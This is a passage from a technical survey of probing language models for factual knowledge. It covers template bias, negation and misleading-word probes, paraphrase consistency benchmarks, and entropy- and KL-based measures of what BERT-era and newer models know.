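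They argue that the search for better templates has mostly found ones whose bias fits the test. For the relation work-location, accuracy on LAMA is 11% with "X used to work in Y" and 40% with "X was born in Y", although the second template asks about birthplace. Some gains have another cause. For citizenship, accuracy rises from 0% with "X is Y citizen" to 44% with "X returned to Y", probably in large part because the new wording calls for the name of a country.

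The accuracy drop reflects more than template bias. LAMA's T-REx facts all have matching Wikipedia text, while WIKI-UNI samples Wikidata, so its subjects are probably more obscure. Veseli and colleagues found with a random sample of Wikidata that such subjects can be much harder. The subject also matters more than "guessing" suggests. Always giving the same answer would be right on at most 1.7% of WIKI-UNI, and BERT-large is right about ten times as often.

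### A reply, and what it costs

Xu and colleagues argue that language models could be sources of facts if one first removes the bias. They run the model on each question with and without its subject, then turn the difference between the two final vectors at the blank into scores for the answers. The results below are for LAMA's hand-written templates. The accuracies are higher than those Cao and colleagues report because the model chooses from a list of answers of the right type.

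| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, LAMA | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| BERT-base, WIKI-UNI | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, LAMA | 51.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, WIKI-UNI | 27.5% | 31.9% |

With the correction, the gap between the two tests shrinks from 17.1 points to 8.2 for BERT-base. Template bias could explain about half of the gap, and more obscure subjects may explain some of the rest. The correction also works for Llama 2, so this much larger causal model has the same kind of bias.

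Always giving the template's top answer is right only 5% of the time on LAMA, compared with 37% for BERT-base. This suggests that a single top answer per template does not produce most of the accuracy, although several top answers together could contribute more. With OptiPrompt, a method that replaces the template's words with vectors trained on similar facts, always giving the top answer is right 16% of the time. OptiPrompt beats the hand-written templates on LAMA by over 12 points before the correction and by less than two afterwards.

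Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as accuracy that had come from the template's bias rather than from knowledge. They point out that most of the newly wrong answers are to questions whose right answer the template favours. But the same would happen if the correction discarded useful information. Because a word's logit depends linearly on the vector at the blank, subtracting the vectors is close to dividing P(y|x) by P(y), which treats all answers as equally common. They are equally common in WIKI-UNI by design, but in LAMA "jazz" is the answer to over 70% of the questions about genre.

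Xu and colleagues also tested the correction after removing all questions whose right answer was among the 32 most favoured by the template. It then improved accuracy on LAMA too, by up to 10.8 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of those favoured answers can now be right, so any method that penalises them will improve accuracy.

Someone who wants to know what a model has learned about a particular person should remove the base rate, but someone filling in a database may want to keep it, as long as the new subjects resemble those in the training text.

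### Capitals and languages

Template bias may help explain why BERT-base's top probability ranks answers so much better for capitals than for languages, although the model is about equally accurate on both. Yoshikawa and Okazaki take the five words that a model predicts most often for a relation and calculate two shares:

prediction coverage = share of the model's predictions that are one of these five words

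answer coverage = share of the right answers that are one of these five words

High prediction coverage means that the model keeps predicting the same words. If answer coverage is also high, those words are often right. The table compares the two relations for BERT-base. Its second row gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better).

| | Capitals | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 65.0% |
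| Area | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| Most frequent predictions | Rome, Baghdad, Paris, Bangor, Kabul | English, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian |
| Prediction coverage | 8.4% | 78.4% |
| Answer coverage | 4.7% | 68.7% |

Every country or region has its own capital, so a model can rarely get capitals right by repeating the same answer. But with the template "X used to communicate in Y", BERT-base answers "English" for 39% of people, and many of those answers will be right without any knowledge of the person. The probability the model assigns to its answer is then a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

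The ten surest answers in each relation only partly fit this. For capitals, all ten are right and have probabilities above 0.99. For languages, the surest answer has a probability of 0.61, and four of the ten are wrong, but none of those four is "English". BERT-base gives Arabic for Muhammad Ali and Latin for the Dutch poet Adrianus Valerius, apparently because of their names. It gives Cantonese for the Hong Kong film-maker Lau Kar-leung, which counts as an error because the dataset lists "Chinese". The poor ranking at the top therefore seems to come from name cues and strict marking, and template bias probably matters more further down the list.

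BERT-base is also underconfident on languages, where 65% of its answers are right but none of its probabilities exceeds 0.61. Template bias can therefore make confidence uninformative without making it too high.

Across all 41 relations, Yoshikawa and Okazaki found that the area rewards lucky repetition slightly less than accuracy does. For BERT-base, answer coverage has a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy and 0.34 with the area (sign reversed so that higher is better). With only 41 relations, a difference this small is weak evidence.

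### Measuring the bias

Zhao and colleagues measure template bias with entropy. They replace the subject with "N/A", with nothing, and with a question mark, average the three resulting distributions over the candidate answers, and calculate

bias level = 1 − H / H_max

where H is the entropy of the average and H_max is its maximum. The result is 0 if the template favours no answer and 1 if a single answer has all the probability. With ten candidates, one at 0.9 and the rest sharing 0.1 equally, H is 0.79 bits, H_max is 3.32 bits, and the bias level is 0.76.

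One example is the relation instance-of, which links a thing to its category. When the prompt has no subject, "science" has an average probability of 8.30% across the relation's templates in MyriadLAMA, but 52.79% with the template "Y contains X as one of its elements". A model using that template would thus start with a strong bias toward "science", whatever the question is about.

Zhao and colleagues measure the bias of a set of templates by averaging their distributions and then applying the formula to the average. If one template gives two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each template has a bias level of 0.53, but the average distribution is even and has a bias level of 0. If both templates give 0.9 to the same candidate, the average still has a bias level of 0.53. The bias level of the average can never exceed the mean of the separate levels,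 so some reduction is close to guaranteed. Averaging removes the quirks of single templates but leaves any preference they share.

The measure also counts any uneven distribution as bias, so a model that had learned exactly how common each religion is would get a bias level well above zero.

### Subtracting the template's share

Yoshikawa and Okazaki's TemplateDiff score is meant to measure how much the subject adds to a model's confidence in an answer. It subtracts the answer's score with the subject hidden from its score with the subject visible. If the model predicts "Paris" only because the template makes that answer likely, the two scores are similar and the resulting confidence is close to zero.

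The paper describes the scores as log probabilities, but its formula subtracts plain probabilities, and this choice can change which answer ranks as more certain. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.60 with the subject and 0.50 without it, and another has 0.05 with it and 0.001 without it. With plain probabilities, the differences are 0.10 and 0.049, so the first answer ranks higher. With natural logarithms, they are 0.18 and 3.9, so the second ranks higher.

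It is unclear from the paper which version the experiments used, but the results fit plain probabilities better than logarithms. When Yoshikawa and Okazaki also used TemplateDiff to choose the answer, BERT-base's accuracy on T-REx fell only from 29.6% to 29.4%. Subtracting logarithms means dividing by the template's probability, which strongly favours rare words. Xu and colleagues' correction does nearly the same, and it lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 4.7 points even with a restricted list of answers.

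TemplateDiff helped a little on facts from Wikipedia. For RoBERTa-base, it had the lowest area of the seven scores on both T-REx (0.558, against 0.562 for top probability) and Google-RE (0.813 against 0.818). The relations where it beat top probability were harder on average, with 23% accuracy compared with 32% for the others. For BERT-large, TemplateDiff and top probability were practically equal.

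TemplateDiff did much worse on ConceptNet's commonsense statements for all three models. BERT-large's area rose from 0.616 to 0.730, and RoBERTa-base's from 0.618 to 0.744. This is probably because the statements are varied and do not share a fixed template. The words around the subject therefore carry real information about the answer, which TemplateDiff subtracts.

### Negation and misleading words

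If confidence reflected whether a statement is true, adding "not" should change it a lot. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into LAMA's questions. They also put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. The table gives BERT-large's top answer in four of their examples, with log probabilities converted to probabilities.

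| Question | Original | With "not" | After a misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can … | fly, 0.61 | fly, 0.74 | talk, 0.82 (after "Talk?") |
| Platonism is named after … | Plato, 0.22 | Plato, 0.79 | Cicero, 0.10 (after "Cicero?") |
| Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of … | Moscow, 0.30 | Moscow, 0.30 | Kiev, over 0.95 (after "Kiev?") |
| Lexus is owned by … | Toyota, 0.25 | Ferrari, 0.37 | Microsoft, 0.30 (after "Microsoft?") |

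The negated Lexus sentence is true, but in the other three examples BERT-large gives the same answer after the negation and is at least as confident in the resulting false statement. On T-REx, negating the prompt left its top answer unchanged for 45% of many-to-one facts and 54% of many-to-many facts. Probabilities were generally somewhat lower after a negation, but Kassner and Schütze found no probability threshold that separates valid answers to ordinary questions from invalid answers to negated ones.

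They also replaced the subject with another, such as Newton for Einstein. For most relations, this changed the ranking of the candidates more than adding "not" did. So the probabilities depend much more on which subject appears with which answer than on what the sentence asserts about them.

Testing models on negated facts may exaggerate the problem. Thousands of words can truthfully complete "A robin is not a …", far more than can complete "A robin is a …", so no one word stands out. People usually write "cannot fly" about a bird when describing an exception such as the penguin, so "fly" is a reasonable prediction after "Birds cannot".

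Kletz, Amsili and Candito (*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, 2024) avoided these difficulties by putting all the necessary information in the text. They started with pairs such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to …" and kept only those where the model repeated the verb. Then they negated one of the two sentences, which rules that verb out. Of four models, only RoBERTa-large broadly responded as it should. BERT-base mostly ignored the negation, and all four often still ranked the excluded verb first. Stored facts overriding "not" therefore can't fully explain these failures.

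Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, reran the negated LAMA questions. On T-REx, BERT-base ranked the original answer first for 29.5% of the ordinary questions and 22.3% of the negated ones. For RoBERTa-base, the figures were 11.9% and 11.4%. RoBERTa-base made fewer errors than BERT-base on the negated questions, but apparently only because it got fewer of the ordinary ones right.

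Rezaei and Blanco then trained the models further to tell whether a sentence follows the one before it or has had a negation added or removed. This cut BERT-base's error rate on the negated questions to 2.4%, while its accuracy on the ordinary ones stayed at 28.8%. They caution that a model answering at random would score perfectly on the negated questions, since any word except the one wrong answer counts as a success. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) also found that further training on questions and answers reduced such errors in BERT and RoBERTa but did not eliminate them.

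Misleading words hurt performance even more than negation did. BERT-large had answered all of these questions correctly, so its accuracy could only fall, and random words provide a baseline for how much any added word would lower it. On T-REx's many-to-one facts, adding a random word before the question lowered accuracy by 22 points, while adding a wrong answer that the model had already ranked highly lowered it by 60. On birthplaces, the drops were 12 and 99.5 points. When Kassner and Schütze inserted 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the misleading word and the question, the drop on birthplaces was still 98 points.

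## How sentence structure and added information change uncertainty about known facts

A misleading word in front of a question can make BERT confident in a false answer, so a helpful addition, such as the type of answer expected, might make a model more certain of the facts it knows. Comparing the entropy of predictions is not enough to test this. If a model never learned where someone was born, its entropy should be high, and a prompt that lowers it may only make the model more confident in a guess. Researchers therefore also need to determine which facts a model knows, and they have to do so from predictions much like the ones whose uncertainty they want to study.

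### Deciding which facts a model knows

Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, use a lenient test of knowledge with a single plain prompt. A model counts as knowing that Paris is the capital of France if "France" is among its ten most probable words for "Paris is the capital of [MASK]". This allows for synonyms and other true completions, such as "Italy" ranking above "Florence" as Dante's birthplace. But by Petroni and colleagues' figures for BERT-large, the model's most probable word is wrong for nearly half of the T-REx facts that pass.

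Some facts can count as known whatever the subject is. There are only seven continents, so a model prompted to list continents will usually have the right one in its top ten answers. Cao and colleagues calculated that a model that always listed the five most common right answers in a LAMA relation would be counted as knowing about half of the facts.

A different test gives the model many wordings of the same question and counts the fact as known if at least one produces the right answer, because a wrong answer may be the fault of the prompt. Jiang et al. (2020), for example, raised BERT-base's accuracy just by finding better prompts. But more prompts also mean more chances of a lucky guess. If each had an independent 2% chance of producing the right answer by luck, a set of 100 would produce at least one right answer 87% of the time. Real paraphrases tend to repeat the same guess, so the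 true figure is lower, but one right answer from a hundred prompts is still weaker evidence of knowledge than one from five. The test is useful for studying uncertainty because it doesn't treat one prompt as the standard for judging the others.

Wording matters for newer models too. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found that minimal changes to a prompt considerably altered which knowledge gaps a test detected in large language models, although the prompt's meaning stayed the same.

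### Telling the model the fact

Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. If a model already knows a fact, telling it that fact should hardly change its prediction. Write P for the model's distribution at the blank before it is told, and Q for the distribution afterwards. The two measures are

entropy score = H(P) − H(Q)

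KL score = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v)), with the sum running over every word v in the vocabulary

A score near zero means that the model knew the fact, and a larger one means that it knew less. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the KL sum, which would make the score negative. Its published scores are positive, so the sign is probably a slip.)

A model can be given a fact in the prompt, as in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to [MASK]", or through further training on that fact. Pezeshkpour notes that further training can be costly and may not be feasible for models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

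The entropy score can miss an error, because entropy doesn't depend on which word is probable. Suppose a model gives Rome a probability of 0.9 and Florence 0.1, then swaps these probabilities once it is told that the answer is Florence. The entropy score is zero, so the fact appears known. The KL score is 2.5 bits, which indicates that the model was wrong.

But the KL score can also make a known fact look unknown. In the invented Dante example, the model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.6, "Italy" 0.3 and "Tuscany" 0.1. If the prompt then states that Dante was born in Florence, the model might give "Florence" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The KL score is then 1.4 bits and the entropy score 1.1 bits, but all three original completions were true, and the added sentence only indicated which one the tester wants.

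A rough calculation shows what the KL score mostly measures when the fact is in the prompt. BERT tends to repeat a word that it has just read, as it did with "Kiev?" before a question about a birthplace. Suppose that Q gives the named answer y a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the rest of BERT's vocabulary. The KL score, in bits, is then almost exactly

21.5 · (1 − P(y)) − H(P)

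The first term depends only on how probable the right answer was beforehand. The second distinguishes confident error from wide uncertainty. If two models both gave the right answer a probability of 0.1, but one put the other 0.9 on a single wrong word while the other spread it evenly over a hundred words, their scores would be 18.9 and 12.9 respectively. The score therefore treats confident error as knowing less than wide uncertainty, which seems reasonable. Because the tester must supply the right answer, the score can help select known facts for a study but can't show whether to trust an answer nobody can check.

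To test the measures, Pezeshkpour set up facts that a model should know to different degrees. He took facts that BERT and T5 (a model that learns to restore hidden stretches of text) had ranked poorly, and removed more words from some sentences than from others. "John is married to Niki" stayed whole, "Mark is married to Emma" became "Mark married to Emma", and two others were cut to "Liam to Ava" and "William Sophia". After training the models on these sentences, he tested them on the full versions. A measure scored a point each time it assigned more knowledge to the fact with the more complete training sentence.

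| Measure | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer | 51.6% | 30.9% |
| Entropy score | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| KL score | 74.5% | 67.8% |

Random choices would get half of the pairs right, so 30.9% is oddly low. Ties may explain it, because a model trained on all the facts may rank every right answer first, and rank then can't put the facts in order. If so, the new measures do better partly because they are finer-grained. The comparison leaves out the probability of the right answer, which is equally fine-grained and an obvious alternative.

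Pezeshkpour then checked whether telling a model a fact in the prompt gives the same score as training on it, using 100 facts per relation. The two scores correlated strongly for BERT and even more strongly for T5. Most of the mismatches were in relations whose answers are places or languages. Those relations are common in LAMA, so prompting, which takes less compute than training, is least dependable for the relations researchers would most often use it on.

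The measures were also only partly successful at predicting errors in generated text. Pezeshkpour had InstructGPT, a causal model, write paragraphs about well-known people and things, and compared the KL scores of the facts it stated correctly and incorrectly. For birthplaces, the average was 1.3 for correct facts and 2.5 for incorrect ones, as expected, since a higher score indicates less knowledge. For citizenship, the pattern was reversed, with averages of 2.0 for correct facts and 0.6 for incorrect ones.

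### One fact in seven sentence forms

Paraphrases usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to know which difference changed a model's answer. Linzbach and colleagues built a benchmark, CONPARE-LAMA, that separately varies the information a prompt adds to the bare fact and the grammar it uses to add it. It contains about 34 million prompts for 60 relations from LAMA, including 29,523 T-REx facts.

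The added information is the type of the subject, the type of the answer, or both. It appears in either an extra clause or an appositive, a noun phrase that stands beside another noun and describes it. These six combinations and the plain prompt make seven prompt forms.

| Added information | As a clause | As an appositive |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's type | Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK]. | The city Paris is the capital of [MASK]. |
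| Answer's type | Paris is the capital of [MASK], which is a country. | type named beside the blank |
| Both | Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK], which is a country. | both types named beside their nouns |

The types come mainly from Wikidata, which lists what kinds of things each relation can connect. In T-REx, a relation has on average about 12 possible subject types and 8 answer types. Some type names sound natural in a sentence, but others are awkward phrases such as "political territorial entity".

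The researchers chose among the types in two ways. Their "quality completion" picks the type for which the model gives the right answer the highest probability. Their "confidence completion" picks the type for which the model's top prediction has the highest probability, whether or not that prediction is right.

The models tested were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and Luke. Luke extends RoBERTa with a mechanism for named entities, but here it received only plain text to keep the comparison fair. The accuracies below are for T-REx with quality completion.

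| Prompt | BERT | RoBERTa | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Subject's type as a clause | 33.6% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Subject's type as an appositive | 32.1% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Answer's type as a clause | 36.5% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Answer's type as an appositive | 26.3% | 25.7% | 23.4% |

The choice between a clause and an appositive changes accuracy by only about two points when the added information is the subject's type, but by 8 to 11 points when it is the answer's type. BERT does worse with the answer's type as an appositive than with no added information. This loss comes from many-to-many relations, where its accuracy falls from 25.2% to 18.7%, while its accuracy on many-to-one relations rises slightly. The effect is starker on ConceptNet's commonsense statements, where all three models get about 2% right with the plain prompt, about 5% with the answer's type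 as a clause, and under 1% with it as an appositive.

Quality completion inflates the gains over the plain prompt because it tries about eight answer types per question and keeps the one that most favours the right answer, while the plain prompt is tried only once. This makes it similar to the test that counts a fact as known if any of several prompts succeeds. The rise from 27.9% to 36.5% therefore combines the benefit of the added information with the benefit of repeated attempts, and the published accuracies don't show how much each contributes.

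The comparison between clauses and appositives is fairer, because both forms use the same list of types. BERT's accuracy with the answer-type appositive fell below its accuracy with the plain prompt, even after about eight attempts, each judged using the correct answer.

The models also kept more of their correct answers with clauses than with appositives. RoBERTa got 6,105 facts right with the plain prompt. It still got 80% of them right under all three clause forms, but only 54% under all three appositive forms. The figures were 79% and 51% for BERT, and 78% and 51% for Luke.

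Giving the models both types of added information at once did not reliably combine their benefits. Linzbach and colleagues compared this with a modest baseline, the accuracy from asking with each type separately and taking the more confident answer. RoBERTa reliably met this baseline with clauses, but neither sentence form reliably met it for all three models.

### Entropy on known facts

For the entropy test, Linzbach and colleagues kept only the T-REx facts for which a model ranked the right answer in its top ten with the plain prompt. They expected added information to reduce uncertainty about these facts, since the models already stored them.

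With clauses and quality completion, average entropy fell as the prompt gained information, including in prompts with both types. With appositives, average entropy rose as the prompt gained information, however the researchers chose the types.

They measure entropy in bits and explain that a value of 3 amounts to a choice among 8 words, but they do not state which candidate words the measure covers. It probably covers the whole vocabulary, because their accuracy test has no fixed answer lists either. If so, a prompt could lower the entropy by making dates and adjectives less probable after "born in", without making the model any less undecided between Rome and Florence.

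Added information can also reduce entropy more legitimately, by making the question more precise, but this still has little to do with knowledge. In the Dante example, the clause "which is a city" rules out "Italy" and "Tuscany". A model that used the clause perfectly would go from 1.30 bits to zero without knowing any more about Dante.

#### How the selection of types and facts affects the result

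Choosing the best of several prompts can lower entropy even when the added words are useless. For example, a model might give each of two candidate answers a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 1 bit. Adding one of five uninformative type labels changes the wording slightly, so the probability of the right answer becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the label. Quality completion picks the label that gives 0.8, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits and makes the answer right. Confidence completion picks the label that gives either 0.2 or 0.8, since both give one answer a probability of 0.8. The entropy also drops to 0.72 bits, but the answer is right only half the time.

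Both methods therefore lower entropy in every form with added information, and quality completion also raises accuracy. This selection could cause some or even all of the drop in entropy with clauses.

The choice of known facts biases the comparison in the opposite direction. The test includes facts because the plain prompt did well on them. Some of those successes depend on a lucky fit between the fact and that wording, so any other wording will tend to do less well. This makes the plain prompt look better than it is and should raise the entropy of all the other forms relative to it.

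The rise in entropy with appositives is therefore hard to attribute to the selection of types, which should have lowered it. The selection of facts could account for some of the rise, but the same selection applied to clauses, and entropy fell with them. The best-supported result is that, on facts a model can roughly retrieve, appositives leave BERT-era models less sure than clauses with the same kind of information do. It is less certain that a clause makes a model surer than a plain question does.

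That doubt grows because the results section reports the fall in entropy for clauses only with quality completion, while the abstract states it without that condition. It would be strange if entropy did not fall with confidence completion, because the label that produces the highest top probability should usually produce low entropy too.

It is also unclear whether grammar is the cause. Linzbach and colleagues suggest that appositives are rarer in the training text, that they convey side remarks rather than assertions, and that an appositive giving the answer's type puts more distance between the relation and the blank. They did not test these explanations separately. In the clause form, the answer's type comes after the blank, as in "[MASK], which is a country". If the appositive comes before the blank, as the explanation about distance implies, the two forms differ in word order as well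 as grammar. A prompt such as "Paris is the capital of [MASK], a country" would help separate the two effects, because it puts the appositive where the clause would go.

#### Whether lower entropy came with more right answers

With clauses, accuracy rose and entropy fell, so the two measures are consistent, though quality completion makes both outcomes more likely. The comparison with appositives is more informative. Appositives naming the subject's type raised accuracy by between 4 and 6 points for all three models, while appositives in general raised entropy on known facts, so the models apparently became less certain but more often correct.

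Entropy can rise on a single question even as the model's answer becomes correct. For example, a model might give a wrong word a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.30, then give them 0.25 and 0.35 after information is added to the prompt, with the rest spread over many other words. Linzbach and colleagues do not show whether this happened often. Their accuracies cover all T-REx facts, but their entropies cover only the known ones, and they do not report how entropy changed on the questions that went from wrong to right.

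A stricter test would choose one type for each relation using other facts, select the known facts with separate prompts, and report entropy and correctness for the same questions. Until someone runs this test, a drop in entropy after rewording a prompt is a weak reason to trust the new answer more.

### Hedging words and stated percentages

A prompt can also state how sure the speaker is. Kissling and colleagues tested this on the BEAR questions with sentences such as "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", the same sentence with "possibly" in place of "certainly", and "I'm 75% confident that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan". They expected the weaker wordings to bring the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, because the models were overconfident.

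The added words are the same in every candidate sentence, so they can change the model's confidence only by fitting some answers better than others. If the model uses the meaning of "possibly", adding that word should make it spread its probability more evenly, because several places are possible as a place of death even though only one is correct.

The table shows the average changes for the six masked and ten causal models in the first version of the study. A positive change in calibration error (ACE) means worse calibration. The causal ACE figure for 25% excludes OPT-6.7B.

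| Added wording | ACE, masked | ACE, causal | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | +0.008 | +0.004 | −1.9 points | −2.6 points |
| "certainly" | +0.011 | +0.027 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 0% confident | +0.016 | +0.037 | −2.2 | −5.6 |
| 25% confident | +0.031 | +0.033 | −2.8 | −5.8 |
| 50% confident | +0.011 | +0.030 | −2.1 | −5.4 |
| 75% confident | +0.010 | +0.029 | −2.0 | −4.7 |
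| 100% confident | +0.005 | +0.034 | −1.6 | −5.0 |

Every wording made calibration worse on average for both kinds of model. For masked models, the changes were small compared with the original calibration errors. BERT-base's error, for example, rose from 0.454 to 0.457 with "possibly". But XLM-RoBERTa-large improved by 0.033 when the prompt expressed 100% confidence, and RoBERTa-large improved by 0.018 when the prompt expressed 0%. Neither result makes sense as a response to the words' meaning, since a claim of complete certainty should not reduce overconfidence.

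The word "possibly" improved calibration by 0.004 to 0.014 in three of the largest causal models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and OPT-6.7B, while "certainly" made all three more overconfident. Kissling and colleagues conclude that larger models begin to respond correctly to such words, while smaller ones are insensitive to expressions of doubt.

The accuracy columns suggest that "possibly" and "certainly" did shift masked models' confidence in the expected direction, but only slightly. For a model that is overconfident throughout, the change in average confidence is the sum of the changes in ACE and accuracy. By this estimate, "possibly" lowered the masked models' average confidence by about 1.1 points and "certainly" raised it by about 0.5. Calibration still got worse with "possibly" because accuracy fell further than confidence did.

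Percentages show no such order. By the same estimate, confidence falls by 0.6 points when the prompt contains a claim of 0% confidence and by 1.1 points when the claim is 100%.

Starting a prompt with "I'm 0% confident that" lowered the masked models' accuracy by only about 2 points, from an average of 16.5%. The phrase fits false statements better than true ones, so a model that used the number should prefer wrong answers, and its accuracy should fall sharply. Gemma 7B lost 13.0 points with 0% and 12.9 with 100%, so its loss seems to come from the unusual opening rather than the number.

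In later results from the same study, some newer models do distinguish the two claims. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B lost 13.1 points of accuracy with 0% and 3.5 with 100%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 14.1 and 7.9 points, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 8.5 and 4.1. ModernBERT-large, the newer masked model, lost 1.6 points with 0% and gained 0.3 with 100%, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

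## What agreement between paraphrases says about correctness

Rewording a question can change BERT's answer even when the new wording adds no information. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three prompts about DirectX, a Microsoft product. For "DirectX is developed by [MASK]", BERT gave "Intel" a probability of about 0.35 and "Microsoft" 0.11. For "[MASK] released the DirectX", it ranked "Microsoft" first with 0.17. For "DirectX is created by [MASK]", it ranked "Microsoft" slightly above "Intel", at 0.11 to 0.10. Of its three top answers, BERT gave the highest probability to the wrong one, and someone who saw only that prompt would have missed the disagreement that casts doubt on it.

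An answer that stays the same under several wordings of a prompt might be more trustworthy than one with a high probability under a single wording. How much more trustworthy depends on how often different wordings lead to the same wrong answer.

### How often the answers agree

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 English paraphrases for 38 relations. It was used to measure consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Consistency was poor for every model tested and varied widely between relations.

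ParaRel makes consistency fairly easy to achieve. As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, the benchmark tests only relations where each subject has one correct answer, and it limits models to the answers in its data for that relation. A model therefore can't be inconsistent by naming two different languages that a person speaks, or by answering "winter" to a question about a birthplace.

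Some inconsistency is reasonable, because few paraphrases mean exactly the same thing. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) uses "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y" as its example of two patterns for one relation. Writers may well complete the first with a city and the second with a country.

BELIEF, the benchmark with a hundred templates per relation, is harder. Zhao and colleagues let the model answer with any word in its vocabulary and compare every pair of prompts for the same fact:

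consistency = pairs with the same top answer / all pairs, averaged over facts

If three of five prompts give one answer and two give another, four of the ten pairs agree, so the consistency is 0.4.

| Model | Average accuracy | Range of accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 15.3 points | 0.168 |
| BERT-large | 11.0% | 15.7 points | 0.171 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 13.6% | 15.2 points | 0.152 |
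| ALBERT, smaller version | 3.6% | 6.7 points | 0.133 |
| ALBERT, larger version | 9.7% | 11.1 points | 0.082 |

BERT gives the same answer to two prompts for the same fact only about one time in six. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy in 50,000 rounds with randomly chosen prompts. If each fact's prompt had been drawn independently, the differences would largely cancel over 24,643 facts and the range would be under two points. The range is wider than that, so each round presumably used one template for a whole relation, as a researcher writing a test would.

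Templates cause most of the disagreement. BERT-base's consistency was 0.57 when only the subject's name changed and 0.15 when only the template changed. It was 0.29 within a group made up of one hand-written template and its 19 close paraphrases by GPT-4, and 0.11 between groups. Zhao and colleagues wrote the templates from different angles, such as "X spent the last years of life in Y" for a place of death, so some of the disagreement reflects differences in meaning.

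The measure also counts two different right answers as a disagreement. Llama 3 70B, a large causal model, got 82% of the prompts right when given four solved examples with the same template, but its consistency was only 0.46. Since 18% of the answers were wrong, both answers must have been right in at least 64% of pairs. Only 46% of pairs matched, so at least 18% consisted of two right answers that differed.

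A model can be more consistent across paraphrases without being more accurate. The smaller ALBERT is more consistent than the larger one but gets far fewer facts right. Whole-word masking made BERT-large more accurate and halved its overconfidence but lowered its consistency.

### The best wording and the lucky one

The accuracy of the whole-word-masking BERT depends heavily on how the prompt is chosen. It is 13.6% with an average template, 37.0% with the best template for each relation, and 45.0% with both the best template and the most favourable name for each subject. If a fact counts as known when any of its roughly 263 prompts produces the right answer, the figure rises to 66.4%.

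The last two steps require knowing the right answers, so nobody could achieve these accuracies on new questions. The 66.4% also includes lucky hits, since one right answer counts even if the other 262 prompts give wrong ones. One could estimate how many hits are lucky by checking how often at least one prompt produces a particular wrong answer of the same type, such as a specific wrong continent.

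Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, ran a similar check on causal models. Their method, ParaEval, is for multiple-choice tests in which a model scores the text of each option. Claude wrote five paraphrases of every option, and each option received the score of its highest-scoring version. On school science questions, rewording only the right answer raised accuracy by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14 points for models with 3 and 8 billion. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

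When every option had the same number of attempts, the two effects largely cancelled out. The smallest English model went from 72.3% to 70.5% on the easier science questions, and the largest went from 54.4% to 56.7% on the harder ones. Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were similarly sensitive to phrasing. Janeiro and colleagues reworded answers, not questions, so their results can't be used to correct BERT's 66.4%, but they suggest that much of such a gain can disappear when wrong answers get as many attempts as right ones.

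A test's wording can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on the same text after translation into Spanish and back. On the easier science questions, the first model scored 2.3 points higher than the second with the original wording of the options, but only 0.1 points higher with ParaEval. Apparently, the two models had learned much the same facts and the original wording suited the first model better.

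### Combining prompts by their probabilities

Jiang and colleagues looked for better prompts without using the test answers. They found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words between or around the two into templates. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts, averaging about 950 per relation, to choose the best prompt or to learn how to weight each one.

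| Prompt | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own template | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Any prompt right | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Changing one word in a prompt made a large difference to accuracy. Replacing "in" with "at" in "X plays in Y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points, and replacing "created" with "made" in "X was created in Y" raised accuracy on its relation by 11 points.

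To combine the prompts, Jiang and colleagues add up weighted log probabilities:

score(y) = Σ wᵢ log Pᵢ(y)

Here Pᵢ(y) is the probability of answer y with prompt i, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

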